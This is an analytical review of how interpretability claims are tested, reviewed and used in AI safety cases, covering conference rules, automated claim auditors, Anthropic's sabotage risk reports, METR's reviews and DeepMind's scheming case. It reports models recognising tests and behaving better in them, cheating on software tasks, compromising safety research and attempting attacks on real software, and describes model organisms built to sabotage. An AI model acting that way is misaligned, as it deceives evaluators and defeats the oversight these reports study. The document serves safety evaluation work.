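NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether a submission's claims are "well supported (e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results)" and whether its authors are honest about its weaknesses. Authors must also complete a checklist, set out in NeurIPS's *PaperChecklist* (2026). The first item covers whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Claims should match the results, including how far they are likely to generalise.

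A strict reviewer could use these rules to challenge any unmeasured claim in this report. If an abstract says that doctors can understand a model but no doctor has seen the model, the claim isn't well supported.

But neither the reviewing guidelines nor this checklist item specifically requires evidence for an interpretability claim. The guidelines mention interpretability once, in the advice on papers for a particular real-world use, as an example of a metric that authors might use to evaluate a method. They don't explain how to measure it. An author could count a model's rules, call the count interpretability, and reasonably believe that this follows the advice.

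ICML's 2025 review form and ICLR's reviewer guide both include a general question about whether the evidence supports the claims. The question covers every kind of claim, but reviewers have to notice a claim before they can check it. Many will read "interpretable" as a description of the model, like "linear" or "two-layer", and look only for evidence of the model's accuracy.

Conferences could fix this by adding one question to the submission form. If a paper calls something interpretable, its authors would state who should be able to understand what, and where the paper tests this. They could answer "We did not test this" as long as the abstract was consistent with that answer. Lin and Liu's proposal for causal claims also depends on disclosure, but authors could answer this question in a sentence or two.

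Adding a checklist question about untested claims might not change much. Authors fill in the checklist themselves, answering "no" isn't normally grounds for rejection, and reviewers still have to compare the answers with the paper. A conference could test the question's effect by adding it for a random half of submissions and comparing the wording of the final abstracts between the two halves.

### A track for refutations

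Schaeffer and colleagues think that improving peer review is mostly impractical, and that conferences should get better at correcting papers after publication. Reviewers have a few weeks, but finding and proving a deep flaw often takes much longer. Once a paper is out, the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editors who can attach a correction to it, and they can't force the authors to withdraw it.

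Critics therefore publish on blogs, on social media or in less prominent journals, where fewer people see their criticism. One published reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) has 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to add a peer-reviewed track for critiques that is as prestigious as the others, where the original authors could help review.

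Their evidence is mainly individual cases and anecdotes, as they acknowledge, and they were among the critics in several of the cases. An independent count of how often good critiques fail to get published would therefore be useful, even if the cases are accurate.

A refutations track would be most useful for claims that someone has already tested and found false. It would help less with untested claims, because a critic would first have to run the missing experiment, perhaps by recruiting doctors to study a model that few people use. Famous interpretability claims have attracted critics without a special track. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, and Leask and colleagues published their tests of SAEs at ICLR in 2025. Claims that go untested are more likely to be minor, like Hassan's about a medical KAN.

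#### What NeurIPS is trying

NeurIPS is trying something similar at its December 2026 conference, with a track for papers that reproduce published results. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reviews the papers first, and they don't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026* (2026), calls failures to reproduce a result "as valuable as confirmations".

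NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) limits the track to claims from top conferences and journals since 2025, which excludes unaccepted preprints and older claims, such as those about attention weights. A larger problem is that an unmeasured claim has no experiment to reproduce. A team could rerun every experiment in a paper, get the same accuracy, and still learn nothing about whether people understand the model. The call also invites papers that extend a claim to new settings, so a team could add the missing user study, but the call doesn't suggest one.

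NeurIPS also has a new main-track category for negative results, which must be surprising and change how researchers see an important question. A study showing that nobody can follow a network with 1,608 curves might not qualify because most reviewers would have expected that result, even if authors keep calling such networks interpretable.

#### Reproduction by coding agents

Coding agents, language models that write and run software, have made checking claims much less work. In *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave volunteers 19 days to use their agents to check papers from that year's ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part and their agents examined 2,226 papers containing 35,908 claims. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one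 false or contested claim in 23%.

The 23% includes disputed claims, so it is not the share of ICML papers that are wrong. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations were mistaken. But the agents also found real errors, including a flawed theorem, and some authors have confirmed problems and started to correct them.

AI agents could run many of the interpretability tests that don't require human participants. For example, they could run the random-network comparison from Heap and colleagues for hundreds of papers that report SAE scores without one. But agents can't easily find out whether radiologists understand a heatmap, so claims about human understanding would remain untested even if every computed result were correct.

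### Peer review before a survey goes online

In October 2025 arXiv, the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use, announced that its computer science section would take survey articles only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review is generally not enough. arXiv made the change because it was receiving large numbers of surveys, which authors could now produce quickly with language models, and many of them were little more than annotated lists of references.

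The rule should keep out some surveys whose authors hardly read their sources. It should also slow the spread of claims, because a survey that takes months to get through review can't present a preprint's claims as background knowledge a month after the preprint appears.

Requiring surveys to pass peer review before posting wouldn't have stopped the label "interpretable" from spreading to new kinds of KAN. The first preprint and the medical model were original research, which authors can still post before review. Peer review is also weak at checking background citations, which make up much of a survey. The researchers who answered Fang and colleagues' questionnaire said they checked these less thoroughly than other citations. A reviewer with a 57-entry timeline to check is unlikely to look up the evidence behind each claim of "high interpretability".

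The rule also applies to position papers, in which authors argue for a view instead of mainly reporting new results. Much recent criticism of interpretability research appears in position papers, including those by Joshi and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues, so the rule can delay criticism of a careless survey as well as the survey itself.

Researchers could measure the rule's effect on accuracy fairly easily by sampling surveys from before and after the change and having people check the same number of citations from each against the sources. A fall in the number of surveys alone wouldn't show that the remaining ones are more accurate.

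### Marking the status of each source

Survey authors can also show readers how much checking each source has had. Barez and colleagues, for example, colour citations orange for books and peer-reviewed papers, and green for everything from preprints to blog posts. This would help readers who assume that every reference in a long survey has passed review.

Barez and colleagues warn against treating green as a sign of poor quality, since some of these sources come from leading laboratories and may have had careful internal review. Orange doesn't guarantee that a paper's claims are correct, since Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, both of which would be orange, as contradicting each other about the same mechanism. Colours also go out of date when a journal or conference accepts a preprint, so readers still have to look up a source's current status.

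The main limitation of the colours is that they show whether anyone reviewed the source, while readers often need to know whether anyone tested the claim. A peer-reviewed paper can call its model interpretable without testing this, and a blog post can report an excellent experiment. A survey could instead mark the evidence for each interpretability claim as a human study, a faithfulness test, a proxy metric or none. In the KAN timeline, "high interpretability" would become "recovered known formulas; no outside users". This would take much longer than colouring the references, but survey authors would only need to do it for sources they cite as evidence of interpretability.

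### Automated claim and citation auditors

Software could do some of this checking. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 language model agents that writes papers from a researcher's data and checks them as it goes. One agent compares each citation with the abstract of the cited paper, and another compares the draft's claims with a ledger of what the experiments support.

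#### The planted-error test

To test these two auditors, Nguyen and Bagci inserted errors into a paper that the system had written. They redirected five citations to papers that didn't support the sentences citing them, and rewrote six claims to go beyond the evidence. For example, they claimed a result for two datasets when it came from only one, and described an unmeasured mechanism as measured. Over three runs, the auditors flagged every planted error. They raised no false alarms on the unaltered citations and two on the unaltered claims, both about mechanisms that the paper had argued for but not measured.

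This is a good result from a very small test. All the errors were in one paper, and running the auditor three times on the same six claims doesn't produce eighteen independent tests. An auditor that catches 61% of such errors would still have a

$$0.61^6 \approx 5\%$$

chance of catching all six in one run.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Two people checked five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single AI agent. They found one wrong number out of 618 and five sentences that claimed too much. One of these sentences said that label noise lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", when the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The claim auditor caught three of the five, though it had caught every planted overclaim.

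While the paper was being written, ScientistCrew's auditor had approved the sentence about linear classifiers because the ledger contained a similar, true claim about logistic regression. Nguyen and Bagci then made the ledger also list what the study had *not* tested. The new version caught four of the five mistaken sentences, but it also flagged 21 of the 173 sentences that people had accepted. An author would have to read 25 flagged sentences to find four real problems, which is reasonable before submission but far too unreliable for automatic rejection. Nguyen and Bagci acknowledge that the improvement may be smaller on other papers because they designed the new rules after seeing the five mistakes.

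Listing what a study hasn't tested suits interpretability well. If twenty students could predict the loan list's decisions, the ledger would record "students, predicting decisions" as tested and "loan officers" and "finding discrimination" as untested. The auditor could then flag an abstract that mentions either untested item. The ledger still has to be correct, because if someone writes in it that the model is interpretable because it has few rules, the auditor will approve the word "interpretable" everywhere.

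#### When the cited abstract overclaims

Citation auditors have a similar weakness. If the abstract of a cited paper calls a model interpretable, an auditor that reads only the abstract will approve every later paper that repeats the claim, because the citation is accurate even though the claim was never tested. To catch an untested claim, the auditor would have to read the full source, look for a test, and follow any citation given in place of one.

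AI reviewers are also uneven at catching citation errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in machine learning and half in astrophysics. The citation errors ranged from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. The best AI reviewer caught 27 of the 45 citation errors in the machine learning papers (60%). Two small models tuned for reviewing papers, one on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, caught fewer than 3% of all the errors in those papers. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rates are probably higher now.

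In astrophysics, the system that had to download and read the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors, and none of the others caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already had more knowledge of that field's literature. If so, relying on memory is risky when checking interpretability claims. A model trained on a hundred papers that call KANs interpretable may accept the claim in a new paper for the same reason a human reviewer would.

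#### Who could use them

Authors can run an auditor on their own drafts, and readers can run one on published papers. Reviewers mostly can't, because NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* forbids them from sharing submissions with language models that the conference hasn't approved. A conference could provide an approved auditor, and should then show reviewers each flagged sentence next to the evidence so they can decide for themselves. James and colleagues similarly recommend using their overstatement scores to prompt closer human review, not to reject papers.

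### Would stricter standards suppress exploratory work?

Several early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt worried that higher standards would slow the field. They compared research to stochastic gradient descent, a training method that takes many quick, inexact steps and usually reaches a good answer sooner than one that calculates each step precisely. Similarly, many rough papers might achieve more than a few perfect ones. Original ideas are often speculative, and in economics, where standards are high, a single paper can take years to publish.

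The best example in favor of sometimes letting untested claims through is the 2012 image classification paper that helped start the deep learning boom. It combined several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive, and the results so important, that delaying publication to run the extra tests would probably have been a mistake.

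But those authors had measured their main claim, that the whole system classified images far better than its rivals. They left open which parts were responsible. The example doesn't justify calling a model interpretable without a test, because then the main claim itself is unmeasured.

Authors can also keep the exploratory work and make a narrower claim, which takes no extra experiments. For the loan list, they could write, "Every decision follows from these ten rules. We have not tested whether loan officers can use them." Lipton and Steinhardt say that meeting their standards often requires only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing. Recruiting radiologists takes longer than that, so for claims about people, careful writing is the more realistic option. Lipton and Steinhardt also say they would rather see an idea shared in a way that breaks their standards than not shared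 at all.

An exploratory paper can be carefully worded and still get attention. Bricken and colleagues called their idea of an ideal set of features a conjecture, and a lot of research on SAEs followed. But they worked at a prominent company, and a student with an unknown method may have more trouble getting attention for a modest claim.

NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for ambitious papers whose scope is too large to validate all at once, but it still asks that their claims be strongly supported. An author could use the category to propose a new kind of readable network, show that it recovers known formulas, and leave testing it with doctors to others.

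All of this depends on how reviewers treat modest wording. If they give a paper a lower score for stating that its model hasn't been tested on people than they would if it just called the model "interpretable", careful authors will be at a disadvantage. The experiment with two versions of the same paper would show whether reviewers do this. Later authors may still drop the qualifier, through the telephone effect, but readers who check the original will find it there.

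## How are interpretability results used in safety cases?

An untested interpretability claim can do more harm in an argument for deploying an AI system than in a research paper. Developers have begun to set out such arguments as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

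Anthropic used almost no interpretability evidence in its first report of this kind, in October 2025. Four months later, it used several interpretability methods in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, but it would probably have reached the same conclusion without them.

### From a top claim to the evidence

A safety case divides a top claim into sub-claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose the top claim is that a model won't sabotage its developer's research. The developer might argue that the model has no hidden goal that would lead it to do so, and that monitoring would catch any attempt in time. Tests in simulated workplaces could support the first sub-claim, and trials of the monitoring could support the second.

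In a safety case, researchers could use interpretability to search a model's activations for signs of a hidden goal, or to run a probe that flags suspicious activations while the model works. They could also use it to check other evidence, for example by investigating whether the model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test.

Whatever the evidence is, the developer needs an argument that connects it to the claim. Suppose researchers have labelled some SAE features as related to deception, and none of these features was active during testing. Let $D$ mean that the model was deceiving the testers, and $F$ that at least one labelled feature was active. The researchers observed $\neg F$. To conclude $\neg D$, they also need

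$$D \Rightarrow F,$$

which means that deception always activates at least one of the features they labelled. Their observation could be accurate and this assumption still false, perhaps because the SAE has no feature for the kind of deception involved.

Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for omitting this argument between its evidence and the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

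Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases before it attempted a complete one, and a 2024 sketch rested on mechanistic interpretability. Such an argument works only if $D \Rightarrow F$ holds for every dangerous kind of reasoning, not just the kinds researchers thought to label. The situations they inspect also have to resemble the ones the model will meet in use. If the model is trained further after the inspection, someone has to show that the findings still apply. A sketch describes what a developer would argue if these conditions held, but doesn't provide evidence that they do.

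Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most AI safety cases begin too late. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development as well as the tests it passed. AI developers tend to examine a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Most interpretability evidence has the same limitation, since researchers usually collect it after training.

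### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's first full attempt covered Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic extended the conclusions to Claude Opus 4.1. The attempt concerned sabotage, which Anthropic defined as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which announced the pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they called it a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance, when they were only describing the risk as they saw it. A month later, a talk by Bowman appeared online with the more familiar but less careful term in its title, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

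Anthropic (2025) states that the pilot did not use mechanistic interpretability, or other tools that examine a model's internals, "in any significant way". Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, based on the model's limited abilities, tests of its behaviour, monitoring, and experience with similar models. Since this conclusion did not rely on interpretability, a mistaken interpretability claim could not have undermined it.

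Anthropic expected to need interpretability evidence later, because a more capable model might recognise tests and deliberately undermine them. It hoped that tools for examining a model's internals would give firmer assurance against this.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also shows why outside questions are useful. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on reading this text. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

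### Looking inside Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about a newer model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has four main claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
2. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
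4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason covertly and carry out complex plans, so it would have great difficulty causing ambitious harm under the existing safeguards.

Anthropic uses interpretability results to support the first three claims, but not as the only evidence for any of them. It says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying them in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out that a person is lying.

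#### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic says the biggest challenge for its assessments is that a model may recognise tests and behave differently in them. As one response, researchers steered the model, altering its activations to suppress features that could lead it to believe it was being tested. They ran most of the evaluations that their argument depends on both with and without steering.

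If a model misbehaves more when researchers steer it to stop it from recognising tests, the ordinary tests probably made it look safer than it is. If its behaviour stays the same, either its good behaviour didn't depend on recognising the tests, or the steering failed to stop it from recognising them. To tell which, researchers need to test the steering itself, for instance on a model they have trained to behave differently in tests. Anthropic's description of the steering gives no figure for how well it worked.

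#### An open-ended search

Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks investigating Opus 4.6 without a fixed list of things to look for. Anthropic's system card, a technical report published with the model, lists three of the methods they used: SAE features; attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on the way to an output; and activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

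Anthropic thinks this investigation would probably have found misaligned goals that were active across many kinds of situations, but doesn't think it would have found misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers didn't study. These limits are sensible, and Anthropic calls the work "exploratory". But "probably" is the researchers' judgement, and Anthropic doesn't give a detection rate for this kind of search.

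METR counted five redactions in Anthropic's report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. None of them is in the passages on interpretability.

| Evidence on Opus 4.6 | What it supports | Validation given alongside it | Would the overall conclusion stand without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited examination of the internals of earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | None; Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards | Yes; Anthropic mentions it only as further reassurance |
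| Steering to suppress the recognition of tests | Opus 4.6 couldn't hide such goals from the assessment | Comparison of results with and without steering | Probably, but with less reason to trust the behavioural tests |
| Several person-weeks of open-ended investigation | The assessment found no such goals, and Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden them | Exercises with deliberately misaligned models, mostly using other methods | Probably |

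### Would the assessment have found a hidden goal?

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with three of the four claims, including the claim that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals. They are "Uncertain" about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden such goals. This uncertainty matters because the lack of evidence is reassuring only if the assessment would have detected dangerous goals that were there.

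METR's main worry was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised many of the tests as artificial. METR also listed misbehaviour that made it doubt how thorough the assessment was. For example, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs on a set of long software tasks. METR considered such behaviour much less serious than a coherent hidden goal, but thought the assessment might have missed other problems too.

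METR didn't rate the steering or the open-ended investigation separately, so its uncertainty isn't a judgment of either one. It describes having the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and results from its own tests, but it mentions no access to the model's activations, which it would have needed to repeat the interpretability work.

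#### Models trained to misbehave

Anthropic's best evidence that its methods can find hidden problems comes from *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to see whether auditors notice. Anthropic refers to three major exercises but lists four:

- Human investigators found the cause of concerning behaviour in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This is the only exercise in which researchers made an extensive effort to make the problem hard to find.
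- An automated auditor identified 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that researchers had produced in Claude Sonnet 3.5 with written instructions.
- The automated auditor rated four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than the matching baselines. A brief manual review found highly concerning behaviour in all four, but also found some in all four baselines.
- A person working with an automated auditor identified three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't wrongly accuse two harmless models. The researchers hadn't explicitly trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

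These results are encouraging for auditing in general but provide little evidence about interpretability. The second and third exercises tested a method that examines behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't isolate interpretability's contribution in its descriptions of the other two. The 7 out of 10 figure therefore can't be used as a detection rate for several weeks of searching through activations.

All four exercises also used weaker models than Opus 4.6. METR had raised a related objection in its review of the pilot, when only the first two exercises existed. It was not surprised that auditors caught behaviours so broad and easy to trigger, especially with access to the training data, and wanted to know whether they would catch rarer or more sophisticated ones.

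#### Which conclusions depend on the assessment?

Anthropic considered eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and rated how much reassurance the model's apparent lack of inclination to sabotage gave for each. It gave the highest rating, "Strong", to three: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments. METR singled out Anthropic's arguments about the same three as weakened by their reliance on the assessment.

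If the whole assessment proved unreliable, Anthropic would have to reconsider these three first. It rated monitoring as only a weak safeguard for two of them, safety research and government decisions. If only the interpretability work proved unreliable, it would matter much less, because the behavioural tests would remain.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would have been less confident without that record.

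METR reviewed two versions of the report. Anthropic revised its text after seeing the first review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Someone who reads only the second review would see a stronger argument than Anthropic first made.

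### A higher risk rating in August 2026

Anthropic's next company-wide report covered February to July 2026. According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The argument also had a new structure. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it:

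- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments in which Anthropic designed training to produce misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment suggests that it is unlikely.

None of the four reasons is as strong as the claim they jointly support. Several moderate reasons can justify a strong claim, depending on how independent they are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two checks would each miss a hidden goal 20% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, such as a model that detects when people are checking it, they could both miss it 20% of the time, in which case the second check adds nothing.

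Interpretability could be especially useful in safety cases because it might still work when a model's behaviour is misleading. However, it is less independent of behavioural evidence than it seems if researchers examine activations only from tests that the model has recognised as tests.

In February, Anthropic's company-wide risk report had a separate heading for interpretability investigations. In August, the headings of the main argument didn't mention interpretability, so any such evidence would most naturally belong in the alignment assessment. This change doesn't show whether Anthropic relied on interpretability more or less than before.

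In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought misalignment risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

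A reviewer who accepts a conclusion because the model isn't capable enough doesn't need to trust any interpretability result. As models improve, that reason gets weaker and the safety case has to rely more on the assessment that METR found inadequate.

#### Redactions and vetoes

Redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions about Opus 4.6, but they mattered more in August, when examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report.

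METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The assessment concerned the speed of research, but an interpretability result could also be redacted if it revealed how a company trains its models. Readers would then have to trust a reviewer's description of it.

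### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro that avoids the question of what goals the model has. Its subject is *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Let $H$ mean that a misaligned model could cause severe harm, $S$ that it is as good at stealth as the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it has enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The argument is

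$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the second premise with the model's performance on tasks designed to measure stealth and situational awareness. This is evidence about behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on any interpretability result.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the case's main weakness was in its first premise. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They praised the clarity of the argument and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, but thought the evidence was much weaker than the claims it was meant to support.

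DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm to a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill to do such harm. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found neither, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. DeepMind also cited two sources as expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers thought the sources showed only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The sources supported a weaker claim than the one DeepMind cited them for, as is true of many citations in the literature on β amyloid.

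The reviewers also gave two examples of severe harm without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software.

The second example, Knight Capital, doesn't meet the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm in the case, so the reviewers set the threshold at $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount, and the reviewers don't mention any deaths or injuries. Both examples were accidents, and someone who wanted to cause the same damage would have to make a harmful change look ordinary. That takes some stealth, but not necessarily as much as the most skilled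 humans have, so the CrowdStrike example is still a good reason to doubt the first premise.

The reviewers had other concerns about scope. "Internal deployment" might mean a research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind also didn't specify whether the case covered only the language model or included the tools and safeguards around it. An interpretability result wouldn't resolve either question, because even a perfect explanation of a model's activations doesn't show which systems the model can change.

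### What can outsiders check in a system card?

System cards reach more readers than safety cases because developers publish them with most major models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, compares the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because those results depend on private tests, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The researchers found similar practices across the industry, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about comparisons between models and test data that had leaked into training.

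Simula's researchers also thought some of the card's wording was more reassuring than its evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card, but the researchers objected that it appeared with little emphasis under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

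Simula's summary doesn't discuss interpretability, but interpretability results are even harder to reproduce than behavioural ones. An outsider with ordinary access can at least try to repeat a behavioural test by sending the model similar prompts. To repeat an SAE or steering experiment, they need the model's activations, which companies don't normally provide for their leading models. A reader of a system card can therefore judge how carefully a developer worded an interpretability claim, but usually can't check whether the claim is true.

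### Has a safety decision depended on an untested interpretability claim?

None of these documents describes a safety decision that depended on an untested interpretability claim. The pilot report used no significant interpretability evidence, and Anthropic says its safety policy didn't yet depend on the report. DeepMind's safety case relies on behavioural tests, and Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise.

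The closest example is Opus 4.6. Anthropic completed the alignment assessment, including the interpretability work, before the model's launch, and planned to publish the risk report shortly after it. Anthropic concluded that the model's ability to recognise tests wasn't preventing the company from learning about important problems, based on better testing, interpretability tools, and observations of the model in real use. The contribution of the interpretability tools is at least partly unmeasured, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they would have revealed a problem that the tests had missed. But the tools were one of three reasons for the conclusion, and Anthropic doesn't say that it would have delayed the launch without them.

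Companies' unpublished decisions could have depended more heavily on interpretability. It is hard to judge how much a decision depended on it even from the published reports, because developers rarely state which evidence they could do without. METR raised this problem in its review of the pilot, when it asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning the results that would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently or proved wrong.

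## How much should an interpretability result change a safety judgement?

A reassuring interpretability result is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have produced a different result. Reviewers can therefore ask whether an unsafe model would have produced the same one.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a misleadingly good safety result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers altered its activations to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% came from behavioural tests, but a tool that reads activations can mislead in the same way.

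### A clean reading, in invented numbers

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model is misaligned. An interpretability tool flags 95% of misaligned models and, by mistake, 5% of sound ones. It doesn't flag this model, so the chance of misalignment becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.05}{0.02 \times 0.05 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.001}{0.932} \approx 0.11\%.$$

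Suppose 200 out of 10,000 models are misaligned, and an interpretability tool misses 10 of them and correctly passes 9,310 sound models. Then only 10 of the 9,320 models that pass would be misaligned.

Now suppose nobody has validated the tool, and the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that it tracks nothing relevant and flags 5% of all models, sound or not. A misaligned model then gets a clean reading with probability

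$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.5,$$

and the same reading leaves the chance of misalignment at

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.01}{0.941} \approx 1.1\%.$$

That is ten times as high as before. A developer who had decided to accept a risk of up to 0.5% would release the model in the first case but not in this one.

Doubt about the tool does much less damage to a warning:

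| Chance that the tool tracks nothing relevant | Risk after a clean reading | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.30% | 26% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

If an interpretability tool finds no sign of misalignment in a model, that result is reassuring only if the tool rarely misses misaligned models, and even a small chance that the tool is useless multiplies the chance of a miss. If the tool does flag a model, the flag is worth investigating even when the tool may well be useless.

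Behavioural tests have a similar asymmetry. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a test. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows it suspected a simulation. Good behaviour from a model with the same suspicion deserves less weight.

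### Why more readings and more citations don't help

Repeating the reading does little to resolve doubt about whether the tool works. If the tool were known to work and its errors were independent, a second clean reading would cut the risk from 0.11% to about 0.006%. If there were an even chance that the tool is useless, the second reading would cut the risk only from 1.06% to 1.01%, because a useless tool passes most models every time.

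Testing the tool on one model known to be misaligned helps much more. A working tool will flag that model 95% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, so a flag raises the odds that the tool works from even to 19 to 1. The clean reading on the new model then lowers the risk to 0.2% instead of 1.1%.

A citation can have the same effect if the cited source reports a relevant test. Otherwise, researchers would probably have repeated the claim whether or not the tool worked, as with the ten surveys that repeat one paper. Fifty papers that call a method "a way to detect deception" without reporting a test don't change the chance that it tracks nothing relevant. A safety case that cites them has the same 1.1% risk as one that cites nothing, but a busy reader is likely to think the risk is closer to 0.11%.

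### From planted flaws to new models

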